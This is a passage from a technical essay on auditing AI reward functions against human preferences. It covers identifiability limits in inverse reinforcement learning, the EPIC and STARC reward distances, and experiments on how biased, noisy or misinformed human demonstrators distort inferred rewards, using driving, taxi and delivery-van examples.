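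Suppose someone drives like policy A but would rather be a passenger in a car that follows policy B. Their driving implies a weight on speed above 5/8, while their choice as a passenger implies one between 2/7 and 5/8. A designer's weight of 0.5 would seem biased against speed when compared with their driving, but would match their choice as a passenger. For a car that carries passengers, the passenger's choice is the right comparison, and relying on the driving data would lead the auditor to make a good reward worse.

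A questionnaire could go wrong in the same way, because many of these drivers would presumably ask for a car that drives as they do and then dislike the result. An auditor would get better evidence by letting them try several unlabelled driving styles as passengers before they choose.

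## What theory says behaviour can reveal about preferences

Even if researchers observe the right people in the right role, a complete, error-free record of what passengers choose fits many reward functions, and more data of the same kind would not narrow them down. This mathematical problem is called a failure of identifiability.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies. For example, a driving reward with weights of 7 for speed and 3 for safety has the same optimal policy as one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

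Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, also preserves the ranking. Suppose a taxi is either at its depot or in town, and at each step it can stay or move. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 0 at the depot and 10 in town. The table shows an original reward, its reshaped version, and a third reward that differs by more than shaping because it deducts 10 points for the trip to town instead of 1.

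| Move | Original | Reshaped | Costly trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to town | −1 | 8 | −10 |
| Stay in town | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Town to depot | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Under the original reward, a taxi that drives to town and stays there loses 1 point and then earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of −1 + 9 = 8. Under the reshaped reward, it earns all 8 points on arrival and nothing afterwards. Under either reward, a taxi that never leaves the depot gets 0, and one that drives back and forth forever gets about −5.3. An analyst therefore can't tell from a driver's behaviour which of the two rewards the driver has, even though the original seems to describe someone who likes working in town and the reshaped version someone who likes the drive there.

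Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose one lane change in 100 ends in a scrape. A driver who loses 100 points for a scrape and a driver who loses 1 point for every lane change both lose 1 point per lane change on average, so they drive identically on this road. The reward for an event that can't happen can also take any value without changing behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these cases are exhaustive. Two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and averaging over chance outcomes turns one into the other. Their proof assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every state. Real records have gaps, which leave the reward even less certain. If no recorded driver ever took a certain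 street, the reward for driving there could be any value low enough to keep them away, from mild dislike to dread.

How much the analyst can recover also depends on the behavioural model. Optimal behaviour reveals almost nothing about how people rank the options they reject. But Skalse and Abate show that a perfect record of noisily rational behaviour, interpreted with the correct model, is enough to rank every policy in the environment where it was recorded.

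*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the remaining ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimator, so better software can't remove it. Analysts can get a unique answer only by adding a convention. They can, for example, fix the reward of a chosen "anchor" action in every state, an approach that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises. If the taxi analyst decides that heading for the depot always earns 0, only the original reward fits, because the reshaped one gives −10 for leaving town. But the analyst would get the same answer for a driver who really did hate leaving town.

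### False alarms and missed faults

An auditor who compares the taxi rewards number by number will mistake the harmless reshaping for the bigger error. The reshaped reward is at an ordinary (Euclidean) distance of 13.5 from the original, although the two rank every policy identically. The costly-trip reward is at a distance of only 9, but under it driving to town and staying has a return of −10 + 9 = −1, so the best policy is never to leave the depot.

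*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example. If a reward function's values are all tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the distance but turns the best policy into the worst.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores scaling and shaping.

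1. The auditor chooses how often each state and action should count.
2. A formula puts both rewards into a standard form. R(s,a,s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random with the frequencies from step 1, and E is the average over these draws:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

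3. The auditor calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfectly opposed rewards.

The standard form adds the average reward for leaving the next state and subtracts the average for leaving the current one, which cancels any shaping. If the depot and the town are weighted equally, the original and reshaped taxi rewards both become 0.05, −0.05, 0.95 and −0.95, in the order of the table. The distance between them is therefore 0, and the costly-trip reward is 0.32 from both.

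This result depends heavily on step 1. If the town counts for 90% of the states and the depot for 10%, the distance between the original and costly-trip rewards falls from 0.32 to 0.06, because the move from depot to town carries less weight. The two rewards would still lead a taxi at the depot to behave in opposite ways. An auditor could therefore make almost any disagreement look small by choosing cases in which it rarely arises.

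STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also ignore differences due to averaging over chance outcomes. To compute one, the auditor picks any fixed policy π and works out its expected return V from each state. The standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ now follows the real probabilities of the environment. The auditor then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

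For the taxi, let π be the policy "always head for the depot". Under the reshaped reward, this policy has a value of 0 from the depot and −10 from town. The formula turns the reshaped reward back into the original. For example, the reward of 8 for driving to town becomes 8 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1. The distance between the original and reshaped rewards is therefore again 0. For the original and costly-trip rewards, half the Euclidean distance after scaling is 0.34.

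### What the distances guarantee

Suppose R₁ is what people want, R₂ is the designed reward, and J₁ is the expected return under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the designed reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is what people lose if the system switches from π₁ to π₂. On the right, the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. A small distance thus rules out a large loss. The paper also proves the converse, that a large distance means people would lose a lot from some switch the designed reward approves of. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

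EPIC's guarantee is weaker. It bounds the loss relative to the size of the reward values, not the gap between the best and worst policies. When the values are large and the gap is small, the bound may hold even if people lose everything they could have gained. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way, but the auditor can use it without knowing how the environment works.

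Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Results were less reassuring in a larger task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. They wrote several rewards by hand and estimated each one's distance from the true reward by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2. A reshaped version of the true reward should have been at 0 but came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, false target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the opposite of the true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but an auditor who rejected anything above 0.5 would have wrongly rejected the reshaped reward.

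Exact EPIC distances are similarly limited in practice because computing them requires the reward for every possible transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is feasible only in small environments.

All these distances also need a reference reward. Skalse and colleagues knew the true reward because they had written it. In an audit, the reference is usually estimated from behaviour, and most inference methods arbitrarily return one of the rewards that fit the behaviour. The distance from the designed reward to the nearest reward that fits the behaviour would be more useful.

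### New roads and new discount factors

Rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. If one lane change in ten ends in a scrape, the driver who loses 100 points per scrape loses an average of 10 points per lane change, while the driver who dislikes lane changes still loses 1. The drivers' behaviour on the safer road did not reveal this difference.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard behavioural models. Some rewards that fit a person's behaviour in one environment are as far apart as possible in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. In nearly any environment, a reward inferred with one discount factor may also be badly wrong when used with another.

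The taxi shows how a tiny change can matter. Let Φ be −10,000 in town and 0 at the depot. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.9, this shaping is harmless, so the reshaped reward fits the driver's behaviour perfectly. If an engineer then trains a taxi on this reward with a discount factor of 0.899, the shaping no longer quite cancels. What remains is

$$(0.9-0.899)\,\Phi(s') = 0.001\times(-10{,}000) = -10$$

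for every step that ends in town. This swamps the 1 point for being there, and the taxi stays at the depot.

These theorems concern what behaviour alone can guarantee. An analyst could reasonably reject a potential of −10,000, and many algorithms would exclude it because they favour small numbers, but any such restriction is an extra assumption. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when they restrict the set of rewards or allow for an algorithm's built-in tendencies.

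An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities when inferring preferences runs into the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to find out afterwards which one a person used. If an auditor infers passengers' rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 because the engineers trained the car with 0.99, the auditor is assuming that passengers discount future rewards at the rate the engineers chose for the car.

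### Preferences and irrationality

All the ambiguities so far arise even if the analyst knows how people turn preferences into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the analyst has to learn this too.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and p is a planner, meaning whatever process turns a reward into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Then

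$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A driver who slows down at every crossing may want to avoid pedestrians and be good at it, or she may want to hit them and always do the opposite of what would achieve this. A rational driver with reward R and an anti-rational driver with reward −R behave identically in every situation, so watching her on other roads wouldn't reveal which one she is.

Many other combinations of planner and reward also explain the observed behaviour. A planner that ignores its reward and always produces that behaviour can be paired with any reward. Another option is a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each moment, paired with a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

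Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation (p, R), a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that this doesn't help. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. A pair whose reward function rewards whatever the person does needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. A believable account of the person is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

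A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd explanations. The result about minus signs is proven, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the believable account is longer is only a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people disagree about what counts as rational and sometimes change their minds. Even without the conjecture, an audit has a problem, because if R and −R are equally simple, simplicity can't establish even whether riders like or dislike collisions.

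### How to narrow the possibilities

In practice, nobody thinks careful drivers are trying to hit pedestrians. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational driver, but it doesn't settle subtler questions, such as whether riders who choose slow cars value safety highly or overestimate the danger.

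*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning about people's planning from tasks in which the reward is known. An auditor could pay people in a driving simulator according to a published score and record how their driving falls short of the best possible. With enough examples, a program can learn to infer rewards from behaviour without a hand-written behavioural model. The method replaces that model's assumptions with the assumption that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the simulator as in everyday driving.

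Observing people in several environments helps with the ambiguities that come from shaping and chance. Suppose a lane change saves 5 points' worth of time. A driver who loses 100 points per scrape will change lanes on a road where the risk is 1% but not on one where it is 10%. A driver who simply dislikes lane changes, by less than 5 points, will make them on both roads. But varying the environment doesn't distinguish R from −R, because an anti-rational driver with reward −R acts the same as a rational driver with reward R in every environment.

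Preferences are even harder to infer from behaviour when the agent's beliefs are also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could see how she reached the decision would know which it was, but the call alone doesn't reveal it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the general problem of which actions remain possible in a new situation, given everything the agent has done so far, when its picture of the world is unknown too. For the same reason, a rider who refuses a fast car may care no more about safety than the designer does but have a different idea of the risk.

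Different kinds of evidence can also rule out different rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint and call the set of rewards that satisfy every constraint the feasible set. In the driving example, riders who choose B and say they would take C over A must have a weight on speed between 0.29 and 0.47. If no weight satisfies every constraint, at least one assumption behind the constraints must be wrong, such as the assumption that people's statements and choices reflect the same preferences.

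### Errors that behavioural models tolerate

Every behavioural model is wrong to some extent. For the three most common models, and assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate show which errors still let the auditor reach the right answer.

One model assumes that people always act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, applies noisy rationality to each action separately, so people take better actions more often. The third, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that people give up some reward to be less predictable. Skalse and Abate suggest it may describe people who avoid plans that depend on getting everything right, such as a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with tight connections.

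| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | Ranking generally not recoverable, even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, if the best action is always the most common | Only a wrong noise level |
| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

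The middle row is fairly good news, because an analyst can still identify the best option despite almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as no bias is strong enough to change which option people choose most often. Suppose the riders with a considered weight of 0.6 and an exaggerated fear of accidents choose B 50% of the time, C 40% and A 10%. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality and estimates a separate value for each option will correctly conclude that B is best, but wrongly rank C above A. If the fear is strong enough to make C the most common choice, the analyst will get the best option wrong too.

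A wrong noise level is harmless if the weights are free to take any size, because it only rescales the reward. If people are twice as consistent as the analyst assumes, all the inferred weights double and their proportions stay the same. But an analyst who fixes the noise level and also forces the weights to add up to 1 may get the proportions wrong.

Small errors in recording behaviour can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee that a small error in the observed behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Someone who very slightly prefers A to B behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers B to A, so a few misrecorded choices can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such weak preferences may be unlikely and that it would be natural to exclude them. In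 an audit, though, near-indifference is common enough to plan for, since riders may have no strong feelings about half the terms in a reward.

These failures may not be visible in the output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that a wrong behavioural model still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. Experiments are needed to measure how large the errors are with real people.

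### Statements that survive the ambiguity

An auditor can find fault with a design without knowing the exact reward. Lazzati and Metelli start from what the auditor wants to do with the reward and ask how much the answer could vary across the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence. To compare two policies, they calculate the difference in expected return under each of these rewards. If the sign never changes, the auditor knows which policy is better.

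In the driving example, the policies' scores for speed and safety are A = (10, 2), B = (7, 7), C = (2, 9) and, added later, D = (9, 5). Riders chose B when D wasn't available, so their weight on speed lies between 2/7 and 5/8.

| Difference in value | Lowest | Highest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −2.71 | 0 | No consistent weight ranks A above B |
| C − B | −2.38 | 0 | No consistent weight ranks C above B |
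| A − C | −2.71 | 2.38 | Undecided |
| D − A | 0.50 | 1.86 | Every consistent weight ranks D above A |
| D − B | −0.86 | 0.50 | Undecided |

The first row counts against the design because the designer's weight of 0.7 ranks A above B. The table also settles one comparison involving D, which nobody was offered, provided speed and safety are all that matter and riders weigh them in the same way.

For an undecided comparison, Lazzati and Metelli recommend the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which here is the middle of the range. For A − C that is −0.17, with a possible error of 2.54 in either direction. With a possible error that large, the evidence is far too weak to criticise a designer for ranking A above C. If riders said they would take C over A, the range would shrink to between −2.71 and 0.

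Behaviour is rarely enough to establish an exact number, such as that the designer's weight is too high by 0.25. It also can't show that a designer was wrong to give points for reaching town instead of for being there. When rewards have many terms, it is impossible to check every reward consistent with the behaviour by hand. Lazzati and Metelli offer an algorithm for comparing two policies, but so far with only a small illustrative experiment.

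Their framework also allows for people who choose imperfectly. An auditor can assume that B is within some margin t of the best option for riders, not necessarily the best. With t = 0.5, the range of possible weights widens from 0.29–0.63 to 0.21–0.69, which still excludes the designer's 0.7. That weight becomes possible only when t reaches 0.6, because A is better than B by 0.6 at that weight. For comparison, the best and worst of the original three policies differ by 3.5 at the same weight.

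The auditor can then report that 0.7 is wrong for these riders unless they habitually choose cars at least 0.6 points worse than the best on offer. The designer may reply that they do, perhaps because they misjudge the risk of a fast car. An experiment could test this by giving riders a known score to maximise and measuring how far their choices fall short of the highest possible score.

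## Experiments on errors in the inferred preferences

People often make choices that don't serve their own aims. An auditor who treats these mistakes as preferences will wrongly attribute the resulting mismatch to designer bias. Experiments give some idea of how large the errors in the inferred preferences are. Most use a simulated person, so the researchers know the true reward and choose which mistakes the person makes.

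### Short-sighted demonstrators

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. A month later, some of them will choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of this reversal, divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 0.2, a month ahead the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, but when the first payment is due they are worth $100 and $91.67. Ordinary discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces this reversal. Researchers distinguish naive people, who don't foresee their change of mind, from sophisticated ones, who plan around it.

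In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) simulated short-sighted agents in a 6 × 6 grid with a small, a medium and a big reward. The clearest result concerns ordinary discounting. An agent with a discount factor of 0.995 reached the big reward in 46% of its runs, but one with a factor of 0.9 did so in only 9% and mostly settled for the medium reward. Zatezalo then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function from the demonstrations. When the demonstrators' discount factor was 0.95 or lower, an agent that followed the estimate never went to the big reward. It went to the medium one about three-quarters of the time and to the small one otherwise. An auditor would mistake the demonstrators' impatience for indifference to the big reward.

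The thesis is weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting. It compares the paths of an agent trained on the inferred reward with those of an optimal agent. The similarity fell from 39% to 25% as naive demonstrators became more short-sighted, and from 43% to 31% for sophisticated ones. But the thesis gives no similarity figure for unbiased demonstrators, and because one move in five was random, even two runs of the same agent would differ. Zatezalo also acknowledges not having time to fully implement the naive and sophisticated agents.

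### Learning biases together with rewards

An auditor who knew exactly how people were biased could correct for it, but correcting for the wrong bias can make the inferred preferences less accurate. Shah and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. An analyst who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might wrongly infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

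Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning by predicting what the person will do, given a map and a reward function. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward that best explained the person's behaviour on a new map. One version first trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. The other, which had no known rewards, started from a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

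The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with seven squares to seek or avoid. One planned perfectly. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and two agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

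| How the analyst modelled the person | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the bias, with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the bias, without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner in place of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

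Noise lowered scores far more than bias did. The network that assumed perfect planning did about as well with the overconfident demonstrator (88%) as with the perfect one (87%), but its score fell to 7% when the overconfident demonstrator was also noisy. This fits Skalse and Abate's proof that the always-optimal model tolerates no errors. Systematic biases mattered less because most of the biased agents still reached the square they valued most, and an analyst could do well knowing little more than which square that was. Among the demonstrators without noise, the lowest scores mostly came from the agent that looked only a few steps ahead and might never find the best square, much like the impatient agents in Zatezalo's grid.

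Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network as the planner loses far more reward than learning biases gains. With the perfect demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the networks less than 90%. Their full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did about half as well as the network that had learned from known rewards.

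Neither way of learning the bias is easy to use in an audit. The auditor knows the rewards only for tasks they set and score. Without known rewards, the method depends on starting from a perfect planner. When Shah and colleagues left that step out, the score dropped to about zero, as expected from the proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from their planning.

### How sensitive the inference is to a wrong model

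No behavioural model is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer.

The pessimistic result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any set of demonstrations and any model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the recorded actions. For example, a driver who turned the wheel by 3.127 degrees would be especially likely to choose exactly that angle but no more likely than the model predicts to choose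 3.126, which is not how real drivers behave.

The optimistic answer is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, π* is how the person behaves, and π̃ is how the model predicts they will behave. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If better modelling halves the divergence, the bound on the error also halves.

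The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action starts to become less popular as a reward parameter rises, it must never become more popular again. Policy B in the driving example satisfies this, because its popularity rises and then only falls as the weight on speed goes from 0 to 1. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates it. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

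The bound shows how the error grows, but it can be too loose to show how large the error is. For a person with discount factor γ* whom the analyst models with γ̃, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this comes to 100. A model could give almost no probability to what the person actually does and still satisfy that limit.

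Hong and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with simulated people. In small grid worlds, these people underestimated the risk of slipping or were too impatient. In a version of Lunar Lander with a movable landing pad, they misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of human behaviour, without sudden jumps.

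Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate all of them together. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed competent flying would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the model.

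This is encouraging, but the test was easy in several ways. The analyst had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The imitation program stood in for the people, so the final model was correct by construction, and each intermediate model mixed that model with competent flying. An auditor who improves a model of riders doesn't know the correct model and may fix one error while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

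### Why the results differ

| Test | Error in the model | What the analyst infers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theorem | Tiny, but concentrated on the recorded actions | Any reward parameters | Error can exceed half the maximum |
| Average-case theorem | Any size | Parameters that the data can single out | Error at most proportional to the model's error |
| Ten Lunar Lander players | Misjudged gravity | Position of the pad | Estimate improves as the model improves |
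| Biased agents in 14 × 14 grids | Six kinds of planning, with and without noise | A value for every square | Noise matters much more than bias |
| Impatient agents in a 6 × 6 grid | Discount factor too high | Which rewards the agents want | The biggest reward is missed |

Much of the difference comes from which errors each test allows for. For their optimistic bound, Hong and colleagues deliberately assume that unlimited clean data would leave only one possible reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems start from the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues also measure the error in the reward parameters, because some new environment could always turn a small parameter error into a large loss. Their bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a car trained on the inferred reward would behave well on other roads.

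Inferring preferences also depends on whether people's behaviour still reveals what they want. Overconfident agents mostly went to the right square by a risky route, so their goal was easy to infer. Impatient agents stopped somewhere else, so their behaviour was misleading. If riders are too hurried to look at the safest option, their choices will be misleading in the same way, however many choices the auditor records.

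An auditor can reasonably rely on the optimistic results when there are few weights to estimate, the observed choices include cases where different weights would lead to different choices, and people's mistakes are spread over many situations. None of these results justifies claiming that the designer's weight of 0.7 should have been 0.6.

### Total reward and regret

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual formula assumes that they compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination and every move has a reward of −1. In one clip the van moves two squares closer, and in the other it moves two squares further away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be split evenly, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the van gets closer.

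Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When nothing is random,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

V* is the total a perfect driver would earn from a given position onwards. At the start it is −5. The van that moves closer ends where V* is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The van that moves away ends where V* is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference of 4 in regret into the usual formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the van that moves closer.

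The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance, because regret measures each decision by its expected result. The total-reward model gives a high score to a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket, while the regret model scores the purchase as a mistake.

Using the wrong preference model can make a correct reward look faulty. If people's answers depend on regret but the auditor assumes they depend on total reward, the best fit gives 0 points for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away. A designer who had correctly written −1 for every move would seem to have overlooked that people value progress. The inferred reward is the designer's reward plus potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential, so it ranks policies correctly on this map. But if the destination moves to the other side of town, a van trained on the inferred reward will still be penalised for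 moving away from the old one.

Another weakness of the total-reward model is that adding the same number to the reward for every move doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length. Rewards of −1 and +1 per move therefore predict the same answers, even though +1 per move would give a van an incentive never to arrive.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them the rewards of a delivery game as sums of money. The van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep and paid a little for every move. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively,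 while guessing gives it 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model is good at predicting individual answers.

The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With between 18 and 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-perfect deliveries more often. With about 180 or more, rewards fitted with either model always did. The researchers had chosen some of the clips to help the total-reward model, however. Without those clips, it had done worse than random driving. An auditor with plenty of varied comparisons may therefore reach the right policy with either model, but should fit both and check whether the complaint against the designer holds under each.

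The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise good decisions. For example, someone can see that a car arrived late without being able to judge whether a lane change was wise.

### Training people to fit the model

The mismatch can also be reduced by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first released in 2025. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training systems on people's judgments.) They aimed to change how participants expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

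In one experiment, the researchers showed 39 people each clip's total reward and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Both groups' preferences moved towards the model based on the numbers they saw, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. In another experiment, the researchers taught groups of ten to calculate one of the two quantities, and again both groups' preferences moved towards the model they had learned. When other trained groups judged a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, only training in total reward still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game had tired people.

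Changing the question had smaller effects. Each group of nine answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The outcomes question moved people significantly towards total reward. The decision-making question moved them slightly towards regret, but the change could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to draw out a third model moved people significantly towards regret instead.

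Closer agreement with the model didn't always improve the inferred reward. People trained in total reward followed that model closely, but the rewards fitted to their answers performed worse than those fitted to the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the total-reward model's problems with identifiability.

In an audit, these methods could make the evidence less independent of the designer's reward. The displayed numbers came from the true reward, which the researchers knew because they had invented it. An auditor has no true reward to display, and the obvious substitute is the designer's reward. Riders who saw its scores would probably shift their choices towards it, and the auditor would then find agreement that the audit had caused. Even without displayed scores, a good fit after training is no evidence that the behavioural model describes people who haven't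 been trained.

Training people on an unrelated game is safer, because it can teach them a way of comparing clips without revealing how heavily the designer thinks collisions should be penalized. The auditor should still keep an untrained group and ask some people the neutral question. If the designer's weight on speed looks too high only when the question mentions decision-making, the wording may be the cause.

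### Mistaken beliefs about the task

People also judge behaviour by what they think will happen next. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a 2026 randomised trial, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, with 211 participants, most of them students. The participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie past holes in the ground. Everyone had the same goal, but half read that the ground was stable and half read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn whether the description they had read was true.

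Each participant rated how likely the elf was to slip, then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored how closely the resulting routes resembled those that make sense on slippery ground. The instructions moved this score by about one standard deviation on both grassy-looking and icy-looking maps. Changes in participants' slip ratings accounted for about 55% of the effect on the grassy maps and a third on the icy ones. The rest may reflect beliefs that a five-point scale doesn't capture, or participants simply going along with the instructions.

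The trial didn't infer any rewards, but a small calculation shows how such an inference could go wrong. In the game, a player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Suppose a shortcut saves six steps but passes one square at the edge of a hole. A player who believes there is a one-in-three chance of slipping there expects to lose about 33 points, and so takes the long way round. If the ground is in fact stable and the auditor assumes that every player knows it, the detour seems to show that players put a penalty of at least 6 points on edges. A designer who had rightly set no such penalty would then appear to have left one out.

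The effect didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so an auditor can't avoid it by replacing comparisons with corrections. The instructions in the trial were blunt, and people's misconceptions about a self-driving car are probably subtler. A simple remedy is to ask riders how likely they think a crash is before asking which drive they prefer. Letting them watch the car may also help, although Shaheen and colleagues point out that a nervous user may never allow the manoeuvre that would prove it safe.

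### Options the person didn't have

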